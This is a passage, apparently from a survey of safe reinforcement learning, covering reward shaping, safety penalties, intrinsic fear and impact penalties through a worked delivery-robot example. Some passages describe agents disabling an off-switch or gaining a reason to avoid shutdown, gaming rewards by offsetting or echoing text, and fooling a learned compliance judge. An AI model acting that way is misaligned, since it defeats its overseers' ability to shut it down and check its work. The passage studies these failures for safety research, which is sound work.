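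| Added reward | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view | Success after training, 7×7 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% | 76% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% | 61% |
| Straight-line potential, lower beside the lava | 56.3% | not tested | 64% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% | 93% |
| One-sided bonus for progress | 7.7% | not tested | 0% |

Every potential-based version had more early deaths than no shaping. The researchers had predicted this from the formula. The potentials are negative during an episode and zero at its end, so stepping into the lava gives an immediate positive shaping reward. With the straight-line potential, this reward is about 0.5 halfway to the goal, while the best step towards the goal gives only about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal give the same total shaping reward over a whole episode, so the ordinary reward still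 makes the goal the better outcome, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal has not learned this yet.

The low potential beside the lava corresponds to the low potential at the delivery robot's ledge. Lowering the potential there did not reduce deaths, because under the formula this also increases the repayment for stepping into the lava from those squares. The one-sided bonus led to the fewest deaths, probably because the agents circled for reward and seldom attempted their task of crossing.

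The shortest-path potential gave the best final success rate, but computing it requires a map of the lava. A designer with that map could instead write a rule against stepping into the lava, which would prevent all deaths. Shaping makes more sense when the designer knows only roughly which states are good, because that isn't enough to write a reliable rule.

Adding a constant to make the potentials positive would reverse the effect at the end of an episode. The lava would then look bad from the beginning, but so would the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried such a shift only on a map with walls instead of lava, so it is unclear how many deaths the shift would prevent.

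### Conditions that programs often break

The proof requires the final term, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$, to disappear. If episodes end in states with different potentials, the agent has a reason to prefer some endings over others. The standard solution is to set the potential to zero in every final state. A neural network that learns a potential will not output exactly zero in these states, so the designer has to impose it, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The drawback of setting the potential to zero, according to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), is that in tasks that reward only reaching the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same total return, even if some came much closer than others.

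Time limits complicate reward shaping. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero when a time limit cuts an episode short, as if the episode had ended naturally. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential there, which leaves a remainder of at most about 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps. The right choice depends on the learning algorithm. The potential has to be zero if the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending. If the algorithm instead estimates the reward that would have followed, that estimate can account for the remaining potential.

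The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the return. Even then, the algorithm may not work with the exact discounted return. PPO learns from estimates that give more weight to nearby rewards, and programs often also rescale the rewards. If the potential is negative, an agent that stands still receives a small positive shaping reward, $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$, at every step. On the map with walls and the 5-by-5 view, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all ten agents without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the reward for standing still was the cause. But when they shifted the potential to make this reward negative, two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

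Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee can survive changes to the potential during training. For this to hold, the potential the agent gains on entering a state must equal the potential it gives back on leaving, even if the designer has revised the potential in between. However, the equivalence with starting Q-values no longer holds. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee does not apply directly when the potential and the policy change together. The two positions are compatible, since a program has no guarantee if the potential gained differs from the potential given back.

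When the potential also depends on the action, the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. A valid potential can still disrupt training. In *RECREG* (2026), an automatically generated potential destabilized learning when used alongside a shield.

### Potentials from language and vision models

The designer has to define the potential, but for a robot in a kitchen there is no simple distance to use. Recent work derives the potential from models that already contain information relevant to the task. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a model two images of a simulated robot arm and ask which is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers and use its score as the potential. They keep the potential below 0.9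 so that reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1, still earns a positive reward after shaping.

The models were small, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and often wrong. On the button-pressing task, they chose the correct image 59% of the time, while always choosing the same image would have been correct about 50% of the time. The arm still learned this task faster than it did with a hand-written dense reward. It also learned all the other tasks faster than with the original reward alone, though only slightly faster on two where the models' answers were no better than chance. When the researchers instead added the learned score directly to the reward, the arm learned worse policies on three of five tasks.

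They also replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. The arm learned slowly at first, but over 20 runs it still learned to maximize the original reward, as the theorem predicts. This is good evidence that errors in a potential slow learning without changing the final result, at least in simulation. A real robot, though, could break something while moving in the wrong direction.

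Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's estimate of progress as the potential. They checked on an MDP with three states that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and it did even when the potentials were up to 20 times larger than the rewards. They switched shaping off in their one learning experiment because querying the model at every step would have taken weeks on their computers, so the paper has no evidence on whether shaping speeds up learning.

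*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shapes rewards for agents that work in text by asking a language model which milestones on a list the agent has reached. The milestones for each task come from one successful demonstration. On simulated household chores and school science experiments, the method raised success by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on the final outcome alone. But the researchers deliberately discount future rewards more steeply than the shaping formula does, so that progress along the way still counts in the return. The potentials therefore no longer cancel, and the researchers acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Reward functions that language models write from scratch generally lack this guarantee too, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes this about its own.

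None of these three groups measured harm. They reported returns or success rates, which would look the same for an arm that learned gently and one that knocked over objects in the kitchen while learning.

### Keeping the guarantee for curiosity bonuses

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps them find distant rewards. Such a bonus depends on the agent's whole history and is not potential-based. It can also attract the agent to danger. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with one widely used curiosity bonus tend to seek out risky situations, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

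Earlier methods restored the guarantee by subtracting the bonus later, either after a delay or at the end of the episode, or by fading it out during training. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that none of these methods did better in Montezuma's Revenge than the unmodified bonus, but that their own method, ADOPS, did. ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the future game reward and the future bonus, and changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is best. This allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out.

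The proof covers an ideal version that knows the true values, but a working agent has only its own estimates, which are least reliable early in training. Even the ideal version would not stop the agent from dancing with skulls unless doing so lowered the game's own reward.

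## Penalties for dangerous states

Unlike potential-based shaping, a large enough penalty can make the delivery robot avoid the ledge, because the robot never recovers the reward it loses.

### The break-even point

Suppose that the robot receives a penalty of $C$ for each fall. The short route then earns $10 - C/100$ per trip on average, and the long route still earns 8. The long route earns more only if $C/100$ is more than 2, so the penalty must be more than 200, or 20 times the reward for a delivery. With a penalty of 50, five times that reward, the short route would still earn 9.5.

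In general, the penalty must exceed the reward the agent gives up by acting safely, divided by the reduction in risk, so rarer dangers need larger penalties. If the robot fell on only 1 in 10,000 short trips, the penalty would have to exceed 20,000.

A penalty can also be too large. Suppose the long route ends in a fall on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot can stay in the depot for a reward of 0. Taking the long route is then the best policy only if the penalty is between about 202 and 80,000. Above 80,000, the best policy is to stay in the depot.

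If the designer in the original example would accept one fall per 1,000 trips, the robot could take the short route 10% of the time, but no penalty reliably produces this policy. The best policy always takes the short route when the penalty is below 200 and never takes it when the penalty is above 200. At exactly 200 the routes tie, so every mixture of them is equally good, including always taking the short route. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example and concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

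### Bounds for longer tasks

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, give a general bound for tasks with many steps. They add the cost so far to the state, so that the agent can take it into account when it chooses an action. An electric car, for example, needs to know how much charge it has used before it takes a detour. If the total cost $D$ of a run stays within a limit $c_{\max}$, the return does not change. If $D$ exceeds the limit, the agent loses $\lambda D$. The best policy is then certain to keep its expected cost within the limit if

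$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\phi^*}$$

Here $\Psi^*$ is the best possible return when the agent ignores costs, and $\bar\Psi$ is the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit in any run. Their difference is the return lost by requiring complete safety. The denominator $\phi^*$, the slack in the limit, is $c_{\max}$ minus the largest possible contribution to any policy's expected cost from runs that stay within the limit.

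For the delivery robot, let each fall have a cost of 1, so the numerator is $10 - 8 = 2$. A trip stays within a limit below 1 only if the robot doesn't fall, so the trips within the limit contribute no cost and $\phi^* = c_{\max}$. A limit just under 0.01 falls per trip rules out the short route and gives a bound just over 200. A limit of 0.005 gives a bound of 400, although anything above 200 would still work, so the bound is sufficient but can be higher than necessary. Calculating it also requires the returns of two best policies, which the designer rarely knows before training. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ as the agent learns.

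Harm that comes with a delay needs a larger penalty, because the agent discounts it. A speeding car may be unable to avoid a pedestrian several steps before it hits them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that harm follows within $H$ steps of the point of no return, and that the agent then receives $-C$ at every step forever. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, every safe action has a higher Q-value than every unsafe one when

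$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the best case after an unsafe action, a reward of $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever, with the worst case after a safe action, a reward of $r_{\min}$ forever.

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and harm within 10 steps, $C$ has to exceed only 0.11 per step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and harm within 100 steps, it has to exceed about 37,600. Massiani and colleagues also find that the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before harm. They prove that a finite penalty is always enough if that delay has an upper limit, and that any larger penalty leaves the same policy best. Both proofs assume a deterministic environment in which the agent can avoid harm completely. When every useful action carries some risk, as for the robot in the depot, a larger penalty can make the best policy useless.

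Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They replace the reward for ending in an unsafe state with a value below

$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{T}{\kappa}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards and $T$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. The "controllability" $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and is the smallest such difference between any two policies. For the delivery robot, $T$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.01, so the formula gives −200. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any milder value makes the best policy unsafe, but the delivery robot is a counterexample. If a fall gave −195 in place of 10, the short route would earn 7.95 on average, which is already less than 8.

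Their agent estimates the penalty as the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. This treats $\kappa$ as 1, which is correct when the agent's actions fully determine whether it ends safely. The delivery robot would set its penalty at around 10, which is far too low to change its route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect accidents to raise the penalty gradually, but a fall with this penalty would only lower the robot's estimate for the short route from 10 to 8 if $\alpha$ is 0.1.

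### Recklessness and inaction

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested lava penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Each step gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gave 1. With small penalties, the agent learned policies that often ended in the lava, which avoided the negative rewards for further steps. With large penalties, it took longer to settle on a policy. The penalty that the agent estimated for itself gave a good balance between avoiding lava and learning quickly.

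A large penalty can also stop an agent from doing its task. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, trained a simulated car to reach a goal on the far side of a circular no-go zone. Without a penalty, the car's average return was 46.38, but it stayed safe in only 1.7% of episodes. With a large penalty it was safe in every episode, and its return fell to −2.10. A car with a learned filter on its actions was also safe every time and earned 7.08, so safety alone does not explain the low return. (The penalized car's returns varied widely over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.49.)

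Language models can fail in a similar way. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model that received separate penalties for echoing its prompt, repeating itself, lacking variety and giving empty answers. Together, the penalties outweighed the positive rewards, and the model learned to echo simple text as the safest option. The developers had to cut the penalties by 60 to 75%.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call one version of this problem the "inaction trap". Developers often train language-model agents by sampling several attempts at the same task and comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them and has no effect on learning. A penalty for forbidden actions may then be the only reason their rewards differ, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to do nothing. When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone,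 success fell to zero in every run.

### When the right penalty fails to teach

A penalty above the break-even point makes the safe policy best, but the agent may still not learn it. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 300, and the delivery robot has correctly estimated the short route at about 10 from trips without a fall. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, its first fall lowers the estimate to −20. The robot switches to the long route but still explores the short one on 5% of trips, and each safe short trip raises the estimate. After 26 safe short trips, or about 520 trips in all, the estimate passes 8 and the robot returns to the short route.

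Multiplying the penalty by ten only raises the number of safe short trips from 26 to 48. The problem is that $\alpha$ gives most of the weight to the last ten or twenty trips, and a fall happens only once in a hundred. A smaller $\alpha$ would average over more trips, but the robot would learn everything more slowly.

A very large penalty causes a further problem in neural networks. It produces a large error, and correcting that error changes weights that the network also uses for harmless states. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause numerical trouble and poor exploration, even though they are harmless in theory. Some programs therefore clip rewards to between −1 and +1, as in the Space Invaders experiment in *Trial without Error*. But clipping can remove almost all of a penalty's effect. If the delivery robot received its reward of 10 as ten separate rewards of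 1, clipping would leave those rewards unchanged and shrink the penalty for a fall from 300 to 1. Falls would then reduce its total reward by an average of only 0.01 per trip.

### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Networks also forget penalties, as the Pong agent in *Trial without Error* did. Lipton and colleagues developed intrinsic fear between 2016 and 2018 to prevent this. Their agent has an ordinary deep Q-network and a second network, the fear model, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. Training works as follows:

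1. The agent acts as usual and stores its experiences.
2. After a catastrophe, the program copies the last few states before it into a *danger buffer* and the earlier states of the episode into a *safe buffer*. The number of states that count as dangerous is the *fear radius*.
3. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch of states, half from each buffer. The correct answer is 1 for a state from the danger buffer and 0 for a state from the safe buffer.
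4. The Q-network trains on the stored experiences, but the program subtracts a penalty for fear from its target.

The new target for the Q-value is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda_t\,F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the fear model's output for the next state, between 0 and 1. If the next state is itself a catastrophe, the target is simply $r - \lambda_t$. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to its full value $\lambda$, the *fear factor*, over a fixed number of steps. Lipton and colleagues found that this gradual phase-in made training more stable, probably because the fear model's first outputs are close to guesses.

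The danger buffer counters forgetting by keeping every dangerous state permanently. After 14 catastrophes with a fear radius of 5, the buffer holds 70 dangerous states. Mixed into a million ordinary experiences, they would make up 0.007% of the data, but they always supply half of the fear model's training examples. The Q-network can still forget an accident, but the fear model adds the penalty again whenever the Q-network trains on a step into the danger zone. An agent that behaves well may still pass through the edge of this zone, so its recent experiences can still include some penalties.

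Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes to the Q-network more often, without a fear model. This network did no better than the ordinary one, and they concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone.

Drawing half of the examples from the danger buffer also exaggerates rare risks. Suppose the delivery robot has taken only the short route, and the ledge is the only state on it. Both buffers then contain only the ledge, so the fear model learns to output 0.5 for a state with a 1% risk. A fear factor of about 4 would make the long route better, whereas an ordinary penalty would have to exceed 200. In a task where some risk is unavoidable, the same exaggeration could keep the agent from doing anything useful.

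### How much return fear can cost

Fear changes the reward, so the best policy with fear may earn less than the best policy without it. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the original best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the best policy with fear earns at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ less reward per step on average. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

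This is because an agent that followed the original best policy would lose at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the fear penalties. The best policy with fear must do at least as well after its own penalties, and its ordinary reward, before those penalties, can be no lower. Lipton and colleagues also prove that the loss due to errors in the fear model shrinks as the model gets more training examples.

The bound guarantees a small loss only if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. The delivery robot's best policy crosses the ledge on every short trip, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound allows a loss of almost $\lambda$. Some loss is also intended, since the robot has to give up 2 out of 10 in reward to avoid falls. In effect, the theorem assumes that the original reward already favours safe behaviour and that the agent's main problem is forgetting.

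### Results in toy problems and Atari

In Adventure Seeker, the game with a player on a hill, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, phased in over 1,000 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped having catastrophes within 14 runs, while the ordinary Q-network continued to have them.

In Cart-Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The ordinary network settled into a constant rate of catastrophes, and agents with intrinsic fear did far better. The fear radius made a large difference. When it was short, some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only during the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20.

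For three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives and scored more points. In Freeway, where a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score but hardly changed the rate of catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent was sacrificing lives for points. If so, the fear factor was probably too small to outweigh the points gained that way.

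### Safety critics and imagined accidents

Later methods often replace the fear model with a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of failure at any future time. It learns much as a Q-network does, with failures in place of rewards, so nobody has to choose a fear radius. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the critic's estimate $Q_{\text{safe}}$ to scale the reward. It multiplies positive rewards by $1 - \lambda Q_{\text{safe}}$, so progress earns less in risky situations. It multiplies negative rewards by $\lambda Q_{\text{safe}}$ and adds a fixed penalty for actual failures. Oddly, this means that a negative reward, such as a penalty for energy use, disappears when the critic estimates no risk.

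They tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, including one in which a robotic hand turns an egg, which breaks if the hand presses with more than 20 newtons. Their method had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, and its returns were similar or higher. But they had to tune the balance between reward and caution for each task. A two-legged walking robot had fewer violations with an aggressive setting, while a four-legged one needed a cautious setting.

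Safety critics still need their penalty weights tuned. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safeguard replaces unsafe actions, and a separate "penalty critic" learns from the unsafe actions the agent proposed. Training was stable with every penalty weight tested on two of four tasks. A simulated quadrotor needed a high weight, but a low weight worked best on a navigation task in which an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal.

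Thomas and colleagues reduce accidents during learning by penalizing the agent for unsafe states it reaches in a learned model of its environment. The agent uses the model to simulate ten steps ahead from states it has already visited, so it can learn from some penalties without an actual accident. On four simulated robots that had to run without falling or hitting their heads, the agent earned returns similar to or better than those of existing safe methods, with a fraction of the violations. Raising the penalty by hand reduced violations further but slowed learning.

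The safety proof assumes that the agent plans for the worst outcome possible under its model. Planning this way made the agent too cautious to explore, so the working version averages over several models instead and loses the guarantee. It also starts with random actions in the real environment to collect data for building the models.

### Penalties that a program can check

A program can often detect exactly when a language-model agent takes a forbidden action, such as running a command that deletes a database. Li and Shi penalize each of these actions individually and keep a separate reward for completing the task. They scale the two signals separately so that neither dominates the other. They also reward the agent for following a rule and start training with a few demonstrations of permitted behaviour.

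One experiment tested the penalty on tasks in which a small model types commands into a real shell. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the agent had not become passive. But it completed only about 10% of tasks, compared with about 12% for the model trained without penalties. With completion rates this low, the experiment gives little evidence of how much penalties would reduce a capable agent's performance. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained with the full method succeeded often and broke almost no rules.

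*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives further evidence that a penalty need not make an agent passive. The training reward dropped by a fixed amount if a run broke a rule at any point. The trained model broke rules for profit less often than the starting model and did more authorized work. It also used extra resources when the rules allowed them, so it had not simply learned to avoid them.

### Recognizing the harm

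All of these methods need a person or a program to recognize harm. Lipton and colleagues require this only after a catastrophe, while Thomas and colleagues ask an engineer to define the unsafe states. Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand and advise against using a learned judge of compliance, because the agent can learn to fool it.

The designer must also choose the size of the penalty, usually by trying several, and outside a simulator each attempt can cause more accidents. In 2026, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its comparison agents, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* also tested a range.

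Even a penalty of the right size can't affect the agent until the agent encounters the harm or something similar. A fear model trained on falls from one ledge may recognize another ledge, but nothing in its training would make it react to a patch of ice. If the robot's only sensor detects falls, the robot can break a flowerpot on every trip along the long route without receiving a penalty.

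## Penalties for side effects nobody listed

The delivery robot's designer could add a penalty for broken flowerpots, but it would not cover garden gates, parked bicycles or anything else the designer hasn't thought of. An *impact penalty* is an attempt to cover all of these at once, by penalizing the agent for changing the world at all. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the reward becomes

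$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the *baseline*, a state the designer chooses for comparison, and $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The weight $\lambda$ has to be small enough that the agent still makes the changes its task requires. For example, an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but it can walk around a vase.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a standard test for side effects. The agent receives 50 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step, and a box blocks the direct path. Pushing the box down into a corner gives a total of 45, but the box can never be moved out. Pushing it to the right takes two more steps, for a total of 43, and the agent can later push it back. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 for a box in a corner, so the shortcut earns only 35 on that score. Two standard learning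 algorithms maximized the visible reward and did poorly on hidden scores like this one, as Leike and colleagues expected.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, which can also tell an agent when to turn back. If this measure is used as a penalty, the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It also fails the box test. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the exact starting position, so both pushes receive the maximum penalty.

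*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

$R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. With discounting, it shrinks with each step the agent needs. Without discounting, it is the probability that the agent can ever get there.

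Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a courtyard laid out as a three-by-three grid, from the middle square on the left side to the middle square on the right. A flowerpot stands on the central square, and each step has a reward of −1. Going straight across takes two steps and breaks the pot, while going around it takes four.

This world has 17 states: 8 with the pot intact and the robot on an outer square, and 9 with the pot broken and the robot on any square. While the pot is intact, the robot can reach all 17, since it can always break the pot later. Once the pot is broken, it can reach only the 9 broken-pot states. Without discounting, the deviation is 8/17, or about 0.47, for breaking the pot and zero for going around it. The shortcut saves 2, so if the penalty is applied once, $\lambda$ must exceed 4.25 to make the detour better.

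Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, each with its own Q-values $Q_i$, and compares each action with a *no-op* $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing for one step:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

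Suppose that in the courtyard, one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the pot is intact, and another gives 1 for each step it is broken, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The table shows the Q-values when the robot stands beside the pot.

| Action | Pot intact | Pot broken | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Break the pot | 0 | 10 | 11/19 ≈ 0.58 |
| Take the first step of the detour | 10 | 8.1 | 0.9/19 ≈ 0.05 |

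Breaking the pot makes the first goal impossible, which changes that goal's value by 10. It lets the agent reach the second goal only one step sooner, which changes that goal's value by 1. Ordinary movement also receives a small penalty.

The auxiliary goals don't have to refer to the things the agent might damage, such as flowerpots. Turner and his co-authors generated goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In a gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner, five of these goals were enough to stop it from doing so. They argue that irreversible damage interferes with many goals at once, so even random goals are likely to be affected.

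### Choosing the baseline

The starting state is a natural baseline, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt, moving towards a customer who will eat it, which is irreversible. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt even though this did not help them reach their goal, a failure called *interference*.

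Interference disappears when the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. But this *inaction baseline* can make an agent undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Leike and colleagues had warned of this behaviour, known as *offsetting*.

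Turner and his co-authors' *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to put the vase back. However, this comparison can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would not save it. To catch such harm, the agent can simulate what would follow each of the two choices if it then did nothing more, and compare the results.

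Delayed effects also matter for off-switches. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, the agent shuts down unless it disables a switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with $\gamma$ at 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. If the comparison instead simulates the agent continuing to do nothing, it includes the shutdown, and the penalty rises to about 250. Disabling the switch gives the agent more options, so the penalty must also count gains in ability, whereas relative reachability counts only losses.

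The table shows which agents avoided the side effect in each of the five gridworlds. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | safe | safe |
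| AUP with stepwise baseline and simulation | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| AUP with one-step comparison | safe | safe | fails | safe | safe |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | safe | safe | fails | safe | fails |
| AUP with inaction baseline | safe | safe | safe | fails | safe |
| AUP counting only losses | safe | safe | fails | safe | safe |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | safe | safe | fails | fails | safe |

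Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The baseline therefore seems to matter more here than the choice between counting states and counting goals.

The winning combination, the stepwise baseline with simulation, still has a known gap. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless the agent closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The combination penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome already includes a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason to close the door, and the paper recommends that baseline.

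That recommendation brings back offsetting. One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing the work. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that no existing baseline makes the agent close the door but leave the rescued vase alone.

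### Results in SafeLife

All of these gridworlds are tiny. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, and wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It can also destroy fragile green patterns without affecting its reward.

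*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled AUP up to this game with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for that reward, followed by 3.9 million steps training on the task with the penalty. For the hardest task, part of this training used easier levels.

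The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
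| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty often reduced side effects without lowering the reward, though it never came close to eliminating them. A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects more in two of the static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this cruder penalty usually earned nothing.

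The results also depended on which levels were used. In another experiment on the easy building task, AUP with the same settings still caused just over half of PPO's side effects. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and the researchers could not explain why. They tested the agents on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels.

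AUP took 8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for PPO. The bigger drawback for safety during training is that the penalty begins only after 1.1 million steps, including the 100,000 random ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns.

### What the designer must still supply

The designer no longer has to list harms, but "doing nothing" must be a sensible baseline for comparison. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would then need a separate safe policy for each kind of task.

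The agent also needs to predict what would happen if it did nothing. The gridworld agents that simulated the future had perfect models of their worlds. Exact relative reachability also requires a value for every pair of states. The courtyard has 289 pairs, but SafeLife has billions of states. AUP needs only one set of Q-values per auxiliary goal, which is why it could scale up.

The weight $\lambda$ is harder to choose. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who can't list the side effects can't compute that score. Turner and his co-authors suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful weights can be very narrow, so the designer may go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that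 is unsafe.

Too high a penalty weight can stop an agent from completing its task. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty for this is exactly the weight, $\lambda$, so agents with a weight above 1 never reached the goal. In SafeLife, AUP became more cautious when the final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic world, where any action soon changes almost everything, a penalty strong enough to prevent harm may prevent all action.

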